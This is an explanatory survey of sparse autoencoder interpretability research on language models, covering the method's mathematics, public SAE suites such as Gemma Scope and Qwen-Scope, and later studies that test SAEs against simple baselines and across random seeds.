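The true features of a real network aren't known in advance, so the researchers compared dictionaries of different sizes instead. They reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so directions that recur across dictionaries are probably real. On a small six-layer transformer, the results looked too different from those on the toy data for them to tell whether the method had worked. They published anyway so that others could start working on the problem.

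Conjecture's code was proprietary, so Logan Riggs and Hoagy Cunningham wrote their own and released it with *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai also repeated the experiment. A few weeks later, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* extended the work to a language model with a residual stream of 32 numbers. The model took about nine hours to train on four consumer graphics cards.

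This second replication also corrected a mistake. In the original results, larger dictionaries seemed to need larger penalties, but this was because a line of code divided the penalty by the size of the dictionary. Without that line, one setting worked across a broad range of sizes. The evidence from the language model was still mixed. Most features in a dictionary of 512 had a nearly identical counterpart in larger dictionaries, but most features in a dictionary of 2,048 did not. Riggs and Cunningham used the post to ask for the few thousand dollars they needed to test whether people could interpret the features, which would pay for queries to a language model.

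### What an SAE computes

The resulting paper was *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), which Sharkey co-wrote. Its SAE turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths c, and then c into a reconstruction x̂:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)
x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of M is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁.

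The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, called the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant α that the researcher chooses.

Suppose the activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three evenly spaced directions: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the activation is twice the second direction, the SAE takes its dot product with each direction and gets about −1, 2 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving (0, 2, 0), and the SAE rebuilds the activation exactly by multiplying the second direction by 2.

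The strengths (1, 3, 1) would rebuild it equally well, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. But their sum is 5, compared with 2 for (0, 2, 0), so the penalty favours the explanation with one feature. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, this SAE finds the right ones but gives each a strength of only 0.5, because their directions interfere. The method therefore relies on few features being active at once, which is also the condition that makes superposition worthwhile.

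### Pythia and a model that nobody outside Anthropic could run

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To measure how interpretable a feature was, they had a language model describe the texts that activated the feature, then use that description to predict the feature's activations on other texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The first five features in one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, so some descriptions helped predict activations but at least one did not.

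On average, SAE features in the early layers scored much higher than individual neurons, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well there, or that later features may be harder to describe from their inputs because they mainly affect the output.

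They also tested the features on indirect object identification. They ran Pythia-410M on one sentence and set selected features to the strengths they had on a sentence with a different name. Moving the model's predictions a given distance took fewer of these changes than edits along principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. In a smaller case study, removing a feature for apostrophes mainly lowered the score of "s" as the next token, as expected of a feature that helps complete "let's".

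Meanwhile, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer at Anthropic. The team had previously tried to avoid neurons with several meanings by training networks without superposition, but such neurons could still appear. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

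Anthropic published web pages for browsing the features in 90 of its dictionaries but did not release the model, so outsiders could not test the features on it. Within weeks, Nanda repeated the study on a one-layer model that anyone could download, and released two SAEs and rough training code with *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, by a member of the Pythia team, explains how that team's project differed from Anthropic's.

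| Study | Language model | Activations | Tokens used to train the SAE | Public model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M and 410M | Mainly residual stream | 10 million | Yes |
| Bricken and colleagues | One layer, 512 neurons | MLP neurons | 8 billion | No |
| Nanda | One layer, 2,048 neurons | MLP neurons | 2 billion | Yes |

The method gave interpretable features in all three cases, which is encouraging, although Nanda checked only eight of the more common features. He thought six were interpretable.

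Nanda also found that about 60% of the features in his SAE were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and that nearly all of these detected the same direction. A second SAE with a different seed converged on almost the same direction (a similarity of 0.96), but he could not work out what the direction meant. A reader then loaded the released SAE and suggested that these features were dying. If a feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction, the penalty pushes it towards a direction that makes it active as rarely as possible, and that direction could be the same for every useless feature. Nanda found this explanation persuasive. Anthropic researchers, who had seen large clusters of very rare features in their widest SAEs, discussed his observation in a note on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread.

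### Dictionaries for GPT-2 small

In February 2024, Joseph Bloom published *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, along with 12 SAEs, one per layer, each with 24,576 features. Many people were already studying GPT2-Small. Bloom had recently needed 20 hours and about $10 of rented computing to train one SAE with 50,000 features. With advice from Anthropic and other researchers, he cut this to three hours for an SAE half the size. At the same hourly rate, training all 12 would have cost less than $20.

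Bloom tested each SAE by replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction and measuring how well the model still predicted text. The prediction loss rose from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer. The average number of active features per token, known as L0, was 12 in the first layer and reached 71 in the tenth.

The night after Bloom posted the SAEs, a reader found an error in the code meant to revive dead features (those that never activate). Bloom ran more tests and concluded that the SAEs were still quite good. They had few dead features partly because he had made the dictionaries smaller, not because the revival method was working as intended.

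OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 small followed in June, according to Neuronpedia's list of releases. The accompanying paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), also describes an SAE with 16 million features that OpenAI trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. OpenAI released the code and the SAEs for open models, but not the GPT-4 SAE. Outsiders could not have applied that SAE to new text anyway, because they had no access to GPT-4's activations.

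### TopK and JumpReLU

OpenAI also replaced the L1 penalty, which causes SAEs to underestimate feature strengths. For example, suppose a feature's true strength is 4 and the SAE estimates it as c. If the penalty is 2c, the loss is (4 − c)² + 2c, which is lowest at c = 3 instead of 4.

A TopK SAE doesn't need such a penalty because it keeps only the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. If the values are 5, 3, 1 and 0.2 and K is 2, it keeps 5 and 3. The researcher can choose the sparsity directly, but every token gets the same number of features, whether it is a comma or the name of a film.

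JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged and the rest become zero. If all the thresholds in the example were 0.5, the SAE would keep 5, 3 and 1. The penalty depends only on the number of active features (L0), so a feature with value 4 adds the same penalty as one with value 3, and the number of active features can vary from token to token. Small changes to a threshold usually leave this number unchanged, so the penalty usually provides no gradient for adjusting the thresholds, and training has to use an approximate one.

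### Suites for larger models

Google DeepMind used JumpReLU for *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the first of several SAE suites for models much larger than GPT-2. It contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity, and more than 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. Lieberum and colleagues call the features "latents" to avoid implying that each one is a real feature of the language model.

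Llama Scope followed later that year with 256 SAEs, in two sizes for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In December 2025 Google released *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) for the newer Gemma 3 models, and in May 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The table below draws partly on a comparison in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

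| Suite | Language models | Activations covered | Features per SAE | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2: all layers of 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | 16,000 to 1 million | Google's own |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B, all layers | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | 32,000 or 128,000 | SlimPajama (public) |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3: all layers of five sizes, 270M to 27B | The same, plus several layers at once | 16,000 to 1 million | Google's own |
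| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, all layers | Residual stream | 32,000 to 128,000 | Alibaba's own |

Gemma Scope 2 also has a full set of transcoders, which earlier suites had included on a smaller scale. An SAE reconstructs the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder takes an MLP layer's input and predicts that layer's output. If a researcher holds the attention weights fixed, the direct connections between features in two transcoders are linear, which makes it easier to trace how one feature affects another. Other dictionaries in the suite cover four layers at a time, or every layer of the two smallest models, to catch features spread over several layers. Some configurations come with extra seeds, so users can check whether a feature recurs.

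Most early SAEs were for base models, not chat versions. Gemma Scope had a few for the chat version of the 9B model, while Gemma Scope 2 has a chat version of every SAE. Six of the seven models in Qwen-Scope are base models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* fills this gap with SAEs for chat versions of Qwen3. Its team trained the SAEs on public text so that others can repeat the process.

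The Qwen team released its suite partly as a tool for developers. In one example, a Qwen3 model replying to an English prompt slipped into Chinese. The team listed the most active SAE features and found one for Chinese text. When they suppressed it, the reply stayed in English. They also used SAE features during further training to reduce unintended language switching and endless repetition.

Users need to know how each suite prepared its data. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which measures reconstruction for 44 public SAEs, both Gemma suites and Llama Scope leave out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs take activations that have each been centred and rescaled. Qwen-Scope's training left out extremely large activations, which mostly occur at the first token, but the Qwen team did not publish the exact cut-off.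 Someone who feeds an SAE a kind of activation it was not trained on could mistake the resulting errors for a fault in the SAE.

### Why people needed to download them

A student could train SAEs for GPT-2 small, but training them for larger models took far more computing power and storage. Training Gemma Scope took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of disk space, or roughly 20,000 one-terabyte drives.

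Most of that space held activations. An SAE learns from billions of them, and storing 8 billion tokens' worth from one location in one layer of the 9B model took about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues stored the activations because they wanted to train many SAEs on them with different settings, and rerunning the language model each time would have cost at least ten times as much. Reading the data fast enough was also difficult, because training a single SAE at full speed required more than a gibibyte per second.

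In a dictionary that covers several layers, each feature needs a separate direction for every layer it helps to reconstruct, and the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues saved some of the training compute by starting from SAEs they had already trained on single layers.

A group with a modest budget could still train an SAE for one layer of a mid-sized model, but one layer isn't enough to trace a circuit from input to output. Lieberum and colleagues covered every layer mainly for this reason.

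### Days of the week in a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues used Bloom's SAEs to search for features that need at least two dimensions instead of a single direction. They grouped the directions in the SAEs' dictionaries by similarity, rebuilt GPT-2 small's activations from one group at a time, and looked for shapes that could not be broken down into independent directions. In one group, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and the months formed another circle.

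Engels and colleagues then trained their own SAEs on Mistral 7B and found circles for days and months there too. To see whether models use the circles, they asked the models questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. GPT-2 small got 8 of 49 right, about chance, so the circle did not enable it to do the arithmetic. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. In these two models, moving an activation to another day's place on the circle shifted the answer to match.

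The circles resemble those in networks trained on modular addition, although nobody had trained these networks on that task. The result also shows a limitation of SAEs, which split each circle into several directions. Someone who looked up those features one by one might never have noticed that they belonged together.

### Features for whether a model knows a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues used Gemma Scope to study why models sometimes invent facts. They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and sorted the names by whether the model could recall facts about them. They searched the SAEs for features that were active on known names but not on unknown ones, or the reverse. Some features separated the two groups for all four kinds of name, so they seem to track whether the model recognises something rather than what kind of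 thing it is.

Strengthening an "unknown" feature in the chat model made it decline almost every question, including those about known names. Strengthening a "known" feature made it more likely to invent answers about unknown names. The SAEs were trained on the base model, so the chat model had apparently learned to refuse by using a signal that existed before chat training.

Two of the four authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had also worked on Gemma Scope, so outsiders did not make this discovery entirely on their own. Anthropic later described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar names suppress a default tendency to decline to answer. Anthropic used a different method and studied its own model, so the finding is less likely to be a quirk of Gemma or its SAEs.

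### Circuits made of features

The circuits in GPT-2 small consisted of attention heads, which can do several jobs at once. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE features instead. They used gradients to estimate how much each feature affected the output, kept those with the largest effects, and estimated the connections between them in the same way.

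They tested the method on a classifier meant to distinguish nurses from professors using short biographies. In its training data, all the nurses were women and all the professors were men. On balanced data, the classifier for Pythia-70M identified the profession only 62% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time. To fix this without balanced data, the team read through the features in its circuit, switched off those that seemed to be about gender, and retrained the classifier with them off. It then got the profession right 93% of the time, and its answers matched gender 52% of the time, close to chance.

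Marks and colleagues trained and released the Pythia SAEs themselves. They repeated the study on Gemma 2 2B using Gemma Scope and again removed most of the bias. This kind of work depends on having SAEs for every layer.

### A feature with holes in it

David Chanin and colleagues used Gemma Scope to find a fault in SAEs. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), they studied features for the first letter of a word, because the right answer is easy to check. One feature in Gemma 2 2B seemed to mean "starts with S", but it was inactive on some such words, including "short". On those words, a feature for the particular word was active instead, and its direction included information about the first letter. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

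The sparsity penalty explains why feature absorption happens. To represent "short", an SAE could use one feature for the word and another for its first letter. But if the feature for "short" also includes the "starts with S" direction, the SAE can reconstruct the same activation with the first-letter feature off. Training favors this solution because it lowers the penalty without making the reconstruction worse.

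Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on small Qwen and Llama models, so it is not specific to Gemma Scope. Changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not get rid of it. Absorption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm, since a feature for deception could look reliable on the examples people check and fail to activate on others.

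One response is Matryoshka training, named after the Russian nesting dolls, which McDougall and colleagues used for Gemma Scope 2. It requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own. A general feature in that part must therefore still fire on "short", even if a specialised feature further down the list also represents it, because otherwise the first part's reconstruction would be worse.

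## Tests of public sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Most properties are harder to check than a word's first letter, so from early 2025 several groups tested SAEs indirectly. They downloaded public SAEs, or trained new ones with public code, and compared them with simpler methods or deliberately random ones.

### Probes on 113 datasets

If an SAE splits a model's activations into meaningful concepts, a probe that reads a few SAE features might need less data and be harder to mislead than one that reads the raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They used Gemma Scope for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and repeated the main experiments with Llama Scope. Two of the five authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda,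 had worked on Gemma Scope.

For each task, the team picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on them. The baselines were five standard classifiers, including an ordinary linear probe, trained directly on the model's activations.

With so many tasks, SAE probes will win some of them by luck. The team therefore compared two imagined practitioners, one with SAE probes and one without. Each tries every method they have, keeps the one that does best on validation data and tests it on fresh data. With plenty of balanced data, the first practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than the second.

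The team had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average in any of these conditions. In eight further tests the text changed after training, for instance to another language, and the SAE probes often coped worse than ordinary ones. Irrelevant features were part of the problem. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight features, one of which seemed to respond to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the probe's AUC by 0.024. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

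### Harmful requests and DeepMind's change of priorities

In a 2025 post, Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar test on a safety task. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks. Some examples looked harmful but came with an instruction, such as counting the words, that made them harmless. The team then tested the probes on other datasets with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to generalize better, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

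The ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new data, and no single SAE feature matched it. Probes with five or more features came close and were nearly perfect on familiar data, but contrary to the team's prediction, their performance fell more than the linear probe's on the new jailbreaks.

One possible cause was that Gemma Scope's chat SAEs were trained on ordinary text formatted as user messages, not on the model's real replies. Fine-tuning the SAEs on such replies helped but did not close the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. Their AUC was less than 0.002 below that of probes on the original activations for familiar data, but 0.048 below for the new data, so the reconstructions were missing information that the probes needed for the new data.

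SAEs did help the team clean the data. One of the features that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. They fixed this before the final comparison, and the fix probably helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar dataset faults without using SAEs, by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

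Smith and colleagues decided to put less effort into SAEs, at least for a while. They said the probing results alone would not have changed their minds. Other groups had also reported disappointing results on steering and on removing knowledge from models. Faults such as absorption had accumulated, and the few successes against proper baselines were mostly in niche settings. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had somewhat over-invested in SAEs, but they still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour.

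Samuel Marks, who had used SAE features to remove gender bias from a classifier, disagreed with part of this in a discussion of the post. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not give probes that generalise better, so the experiment did not really test whether SAEs find the right concepts. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the features and discard the irrelevant ones. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. The team conceded in the post that it had become less sure that even an ideal SAE should win.

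Marks also accepted that simply deleting gendered words worked well on his own example task, telling nurses from professors. He concluded that the task had been easier than he thought, but he still expected interpretability to help where nobody can collect data that isolates the unwanted concept.

DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December of the same year. All six people who wrote its technical paper had also signed the post. The post had recommended keeping SAEs in the toolkit and had praised Matryoshka training, which the new suite used, so the release was less of a reversal than it seems.

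### Steering with one feature

Probing tests whether a feature detects a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether strengthening a feature makes a model write about that concept. It took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope features, so each concept supposedly had a matching SAE feature. A language model wrote 144 examples per concept to train the competing methods.

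To test steering, the researchers gave Gemma 2 ordinary instructions while altering its activations. Another language model gave each reply three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the target concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2, for example, give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the final score zero, so a reply that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the instruction scores zero.

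| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
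| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means is a very simple method. It averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat SAEs on both tasks. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, also changes activations along one direction per concept, so a limit on what a single direction can do can't explain the SAEs' low steering scores.

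Much of the SAEs' trouble with detection came from the feature descriptions. When Wu and colleagues ignored them and used labelled examples to find the best feature, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Counting words did equally well, though, and the newly chosen features were no better at steering. The researchers acknowledged that Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions often focus on individual words and miss broader ideas, and that better descriptions might raise the scores.

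Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up with *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal. They took their labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where people tag their own posts. If a Gemma Scope feature was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball", they labelled it "baseball". They kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum and used them to steer Gemma 2 9B. On several forums, the average score was close to the one AxBench had reported for LoRA and far above the one it had reported for SAEs. Prompting still scored higher, and its own score rose with the simpler labels.

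These results show that some public features steer much better than AxBench suggested. However, Jørgensen and Hansen selected features that already had a good match, and compared them with a LoRA score for a different set of concepts. Someone who starts with a particular concept may not find a suitable feature. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe steering as controlled damage to the model and see it mainly as a way to check what a feature means.

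### The case for discovery

In the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that these tests evaluated SAEs on the wrong tasks. In each one, the researcher names a concept in advance and tests how well a method can detect it or add it to a text. A linear probe has an advantage at detection because it can use all the information in the activations, and an SAE's features cannot contain more. Chat models are trained to follow instructions, so prompting is a natural way to steer them.

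SAEs may be more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. For example, a researcher might want to know what makes people click on a news headline. An SAE trained on headlines provides a list of candidates, such as protests, cats or direct requests, and the researcher can check which of them predict clicks. An ordinary probe can't provide this list, because a researcher has to choose the concept before training it. Peng and colleagues also count studies of how a language model plans a line of poetry or adds two numbers as discovery of unknown concepts.

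The distinction fits most of the evidence, including DeepMind's discovery of the question marks. But SAEs used for discovery also need to be compared with baselines. One participant in the discussion of the DeepMind post compared SAEs to clustering, an older family of methods for finding groups in unlabelled data, and said it was unclear whether SAEs lead to better hypotheses than methods that never look inside the model. Marks gave the example of a game from his own work in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective, and searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs.

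### Good scores for untrained networks

Researchers usually judge an SAE feature as Cunningham and colleagues did, by how well a language model's description of it predicts where it is active. A high score suggests that the feature has a clear meaning, but that meaning might come from the text rather than from anything the network learned. Years earlier, researchers had compared probes on trained and untrained networks to check for the same problem.

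Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. In some copies, they replaced all the weights with random numbers with the same mean and spread as the originals. They also used Pythia's public checkpoints from before the first training step. As a control, they fed a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so repeated tokens had different vectors.

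In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and randomised scores differed more in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer transformer. The overlap therefore depends on model size and is greatest in the larger models, which people most want to understand.

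SAEs trained on a random network can get good scores because the network still responds to each word consistently. If "bank" always produces a similar activation, an SAE can learn a feature for "bank", which is easy to describe. To check for this, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on four tokens has 2 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. So SAEs did find something different in trained networks, but the usual scores didn't reflect the difference.

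### Planted features and random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reused Conjecture's approach of planting known features in artificial activations. They planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. This ratio of features to dimensions is closer to that of modern SAEs than Conjecture's two to one. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 features and the right level of sparsity, which nobody could do for a real model.

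When all the planted features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three newer types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, and BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200. All three still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations.

The second test was more realistic, with features that appeared in anywhere from about one in 16 examples to one in 300,000. All four types now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can reduce its error much more by representing common features well than by representing very rare ones. This is a concern for anyone hoping to find a rare but dangerous behaviour. But the artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in real text, so the exact percentages may not carry over to language models.

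Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations while restricting what some parts could learn. They used a public training library, and each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor. One version kept the dictionary directions at their random starting values. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could change but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value. The main tests used the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

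| Test | Fully trained SAE | Soft-frozen SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen SAE can still learn a good deal, because its directions can move some way from their random starting points. For example, a direction that starts at (1, 0) can move to (0.8, 0.6). This keeps the required similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and gives it a similarity of 0.6 to a useful feature along (0, 1). Two random directions in a space as large as Gemma's would normally have a similarity close to zero. The completely frozen directions did worse on some tests, scoring 0.58 for variance explained and 0.57 to 0.62 for changing facts. They matched the trained SAE on one of the probing tests, at 0.70, perhaps because a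 dictionary with more than 70,000 features will contain some that fit a concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on SAEs themselves. They suggest that anyone who proposes a new type of SAE should show that it clearly beats the frozen versions.

### A second training run finds different features

If SAEs uncover the features a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seeds. The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm that matches features across the two SAEs to maximize total similarity. Each SAE has one set of directions for detecting features and another for rebuilding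 the activations. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner under both sets, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

By this measure, two SAEs with about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. The shared fraction was smaller for larger SAEs and rose with longer training.

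The unmatched features were harder to describe on average than the shared ones, but some had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Any one SAE will therefore miss some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up a model's activations and shouldn't be taken as a complete list of the model's features.

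SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies found over 90% agreement for GPT-2, but they used L1 SAEs with fewer features.

The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, training on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well as the larger run, but only 2% of the features closely matched those of that run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Stopping training once the reconstruction looks good can therefore leave a rather arbitrary set of features.

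Ghosh and colleagues also cite a more reassuring result by Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the features that change between seeds contribute little to the reconstruction, and that groups of them cover much the same region of activation space each time. If so, SAEs trained with different seeds capture much the same region but divide it into different features.

### When one direction dominates

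In November 2026, Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan reported in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that, for several models, an SAE's most important features were less likely than others to recur in an SAE trained with another seed. They ranked each SAE's features by how much worse the language model predicted text when they set that feature to zero. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in the other SAE, while about 27 would be expected to have none if the 50 were chosen at random.

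They traced this to a few enormous activations, often at the first token. Because of these, most of the variance in a middle layer lies along a single direction, the first principal component, which accounts for 97% of the variance in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

A TopK SAE can rebuild this direction in many ways. Suppose the activation is (10, 0, 0). One feature along (1, 0, 0) with strength 10 would reproduce it exactly. So would two features along (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), each with strength 6.25, because the 0.6 and −0.6 cancel. Training with another seed might produce (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.8, 0, −0.6) instead. All these solutions have zero error, and TopK limits only the number of active features, so it doesn't favor any solution over another if both fit within that limit. The similarity between a feature from the first pair and one from the second is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which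 is below the threshold of 0.7, so none of these features would count as shared.

Setting the first feature in the first pair to zero leaves (5, −3.75, 0). The main value has halved, and a false −3.75 has appeared in the second dimension because nothing cancels it. This can badly disrupt the language model and make the feature look very important. Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside the dominant direction. In four models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature.

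An L1 penalty should prevent the problem because it penalizes total strength, which is 10 for the single feature and 12.5 for each pair. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to their GPT-2 SAEs, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%.

The dominant direction also makes reconstructions look better than they are. Let w be its share of the variance. The total unexplained fraction is

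total = w × (unexplained along the direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere).

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction of a model's activations almost perfectly, so nearly all of their reported error comes from the other directions. If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance, the error in the other directions is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported error. For example, if w is 0.99 and an SAE misses 20% of the remaining variance, its reported error is only 0.2%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

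They correct this by removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards, so the SAE never has to represent it. People who already have an SAE can leave it unchanged and drop from the ranking any feature whose squared similarity to the direction is 0.01 or more. This removes at most 4% of the features and brings the recurrence of the top 50 to between 77.5% and 96%.

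The retrained SAEs also reconstructed the rest of the activations with 0.8% to 33.9% less error, depending on the model. But across the whole dictionary, only 44% to 68% of features recurred after the correction, about the same as before. The correction therefore solves the problem for the top-ranked features but leaves most of the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose found.

The size of the problem also depends on how a researcher removes a feature. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's strength with another of its usual nonzero values, 83% of the top 50 recurred for GPT-2 even without the correction. Only 27.5% did for Pythia-1.4B, so the choice of intervention can't be the whole explanation.

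### Gemma 2 as an exception

The results differ sharply between models. The table gives the percentage of features that recur in an SAE trained with a different seed. Two features match if the directions used for reconstruction have a similarity of at least 0.7.

| Model | Variance in the dominant direction | All features | Top 50 | Top 50 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
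| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 62.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 49.0% | 13.0% | 83.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
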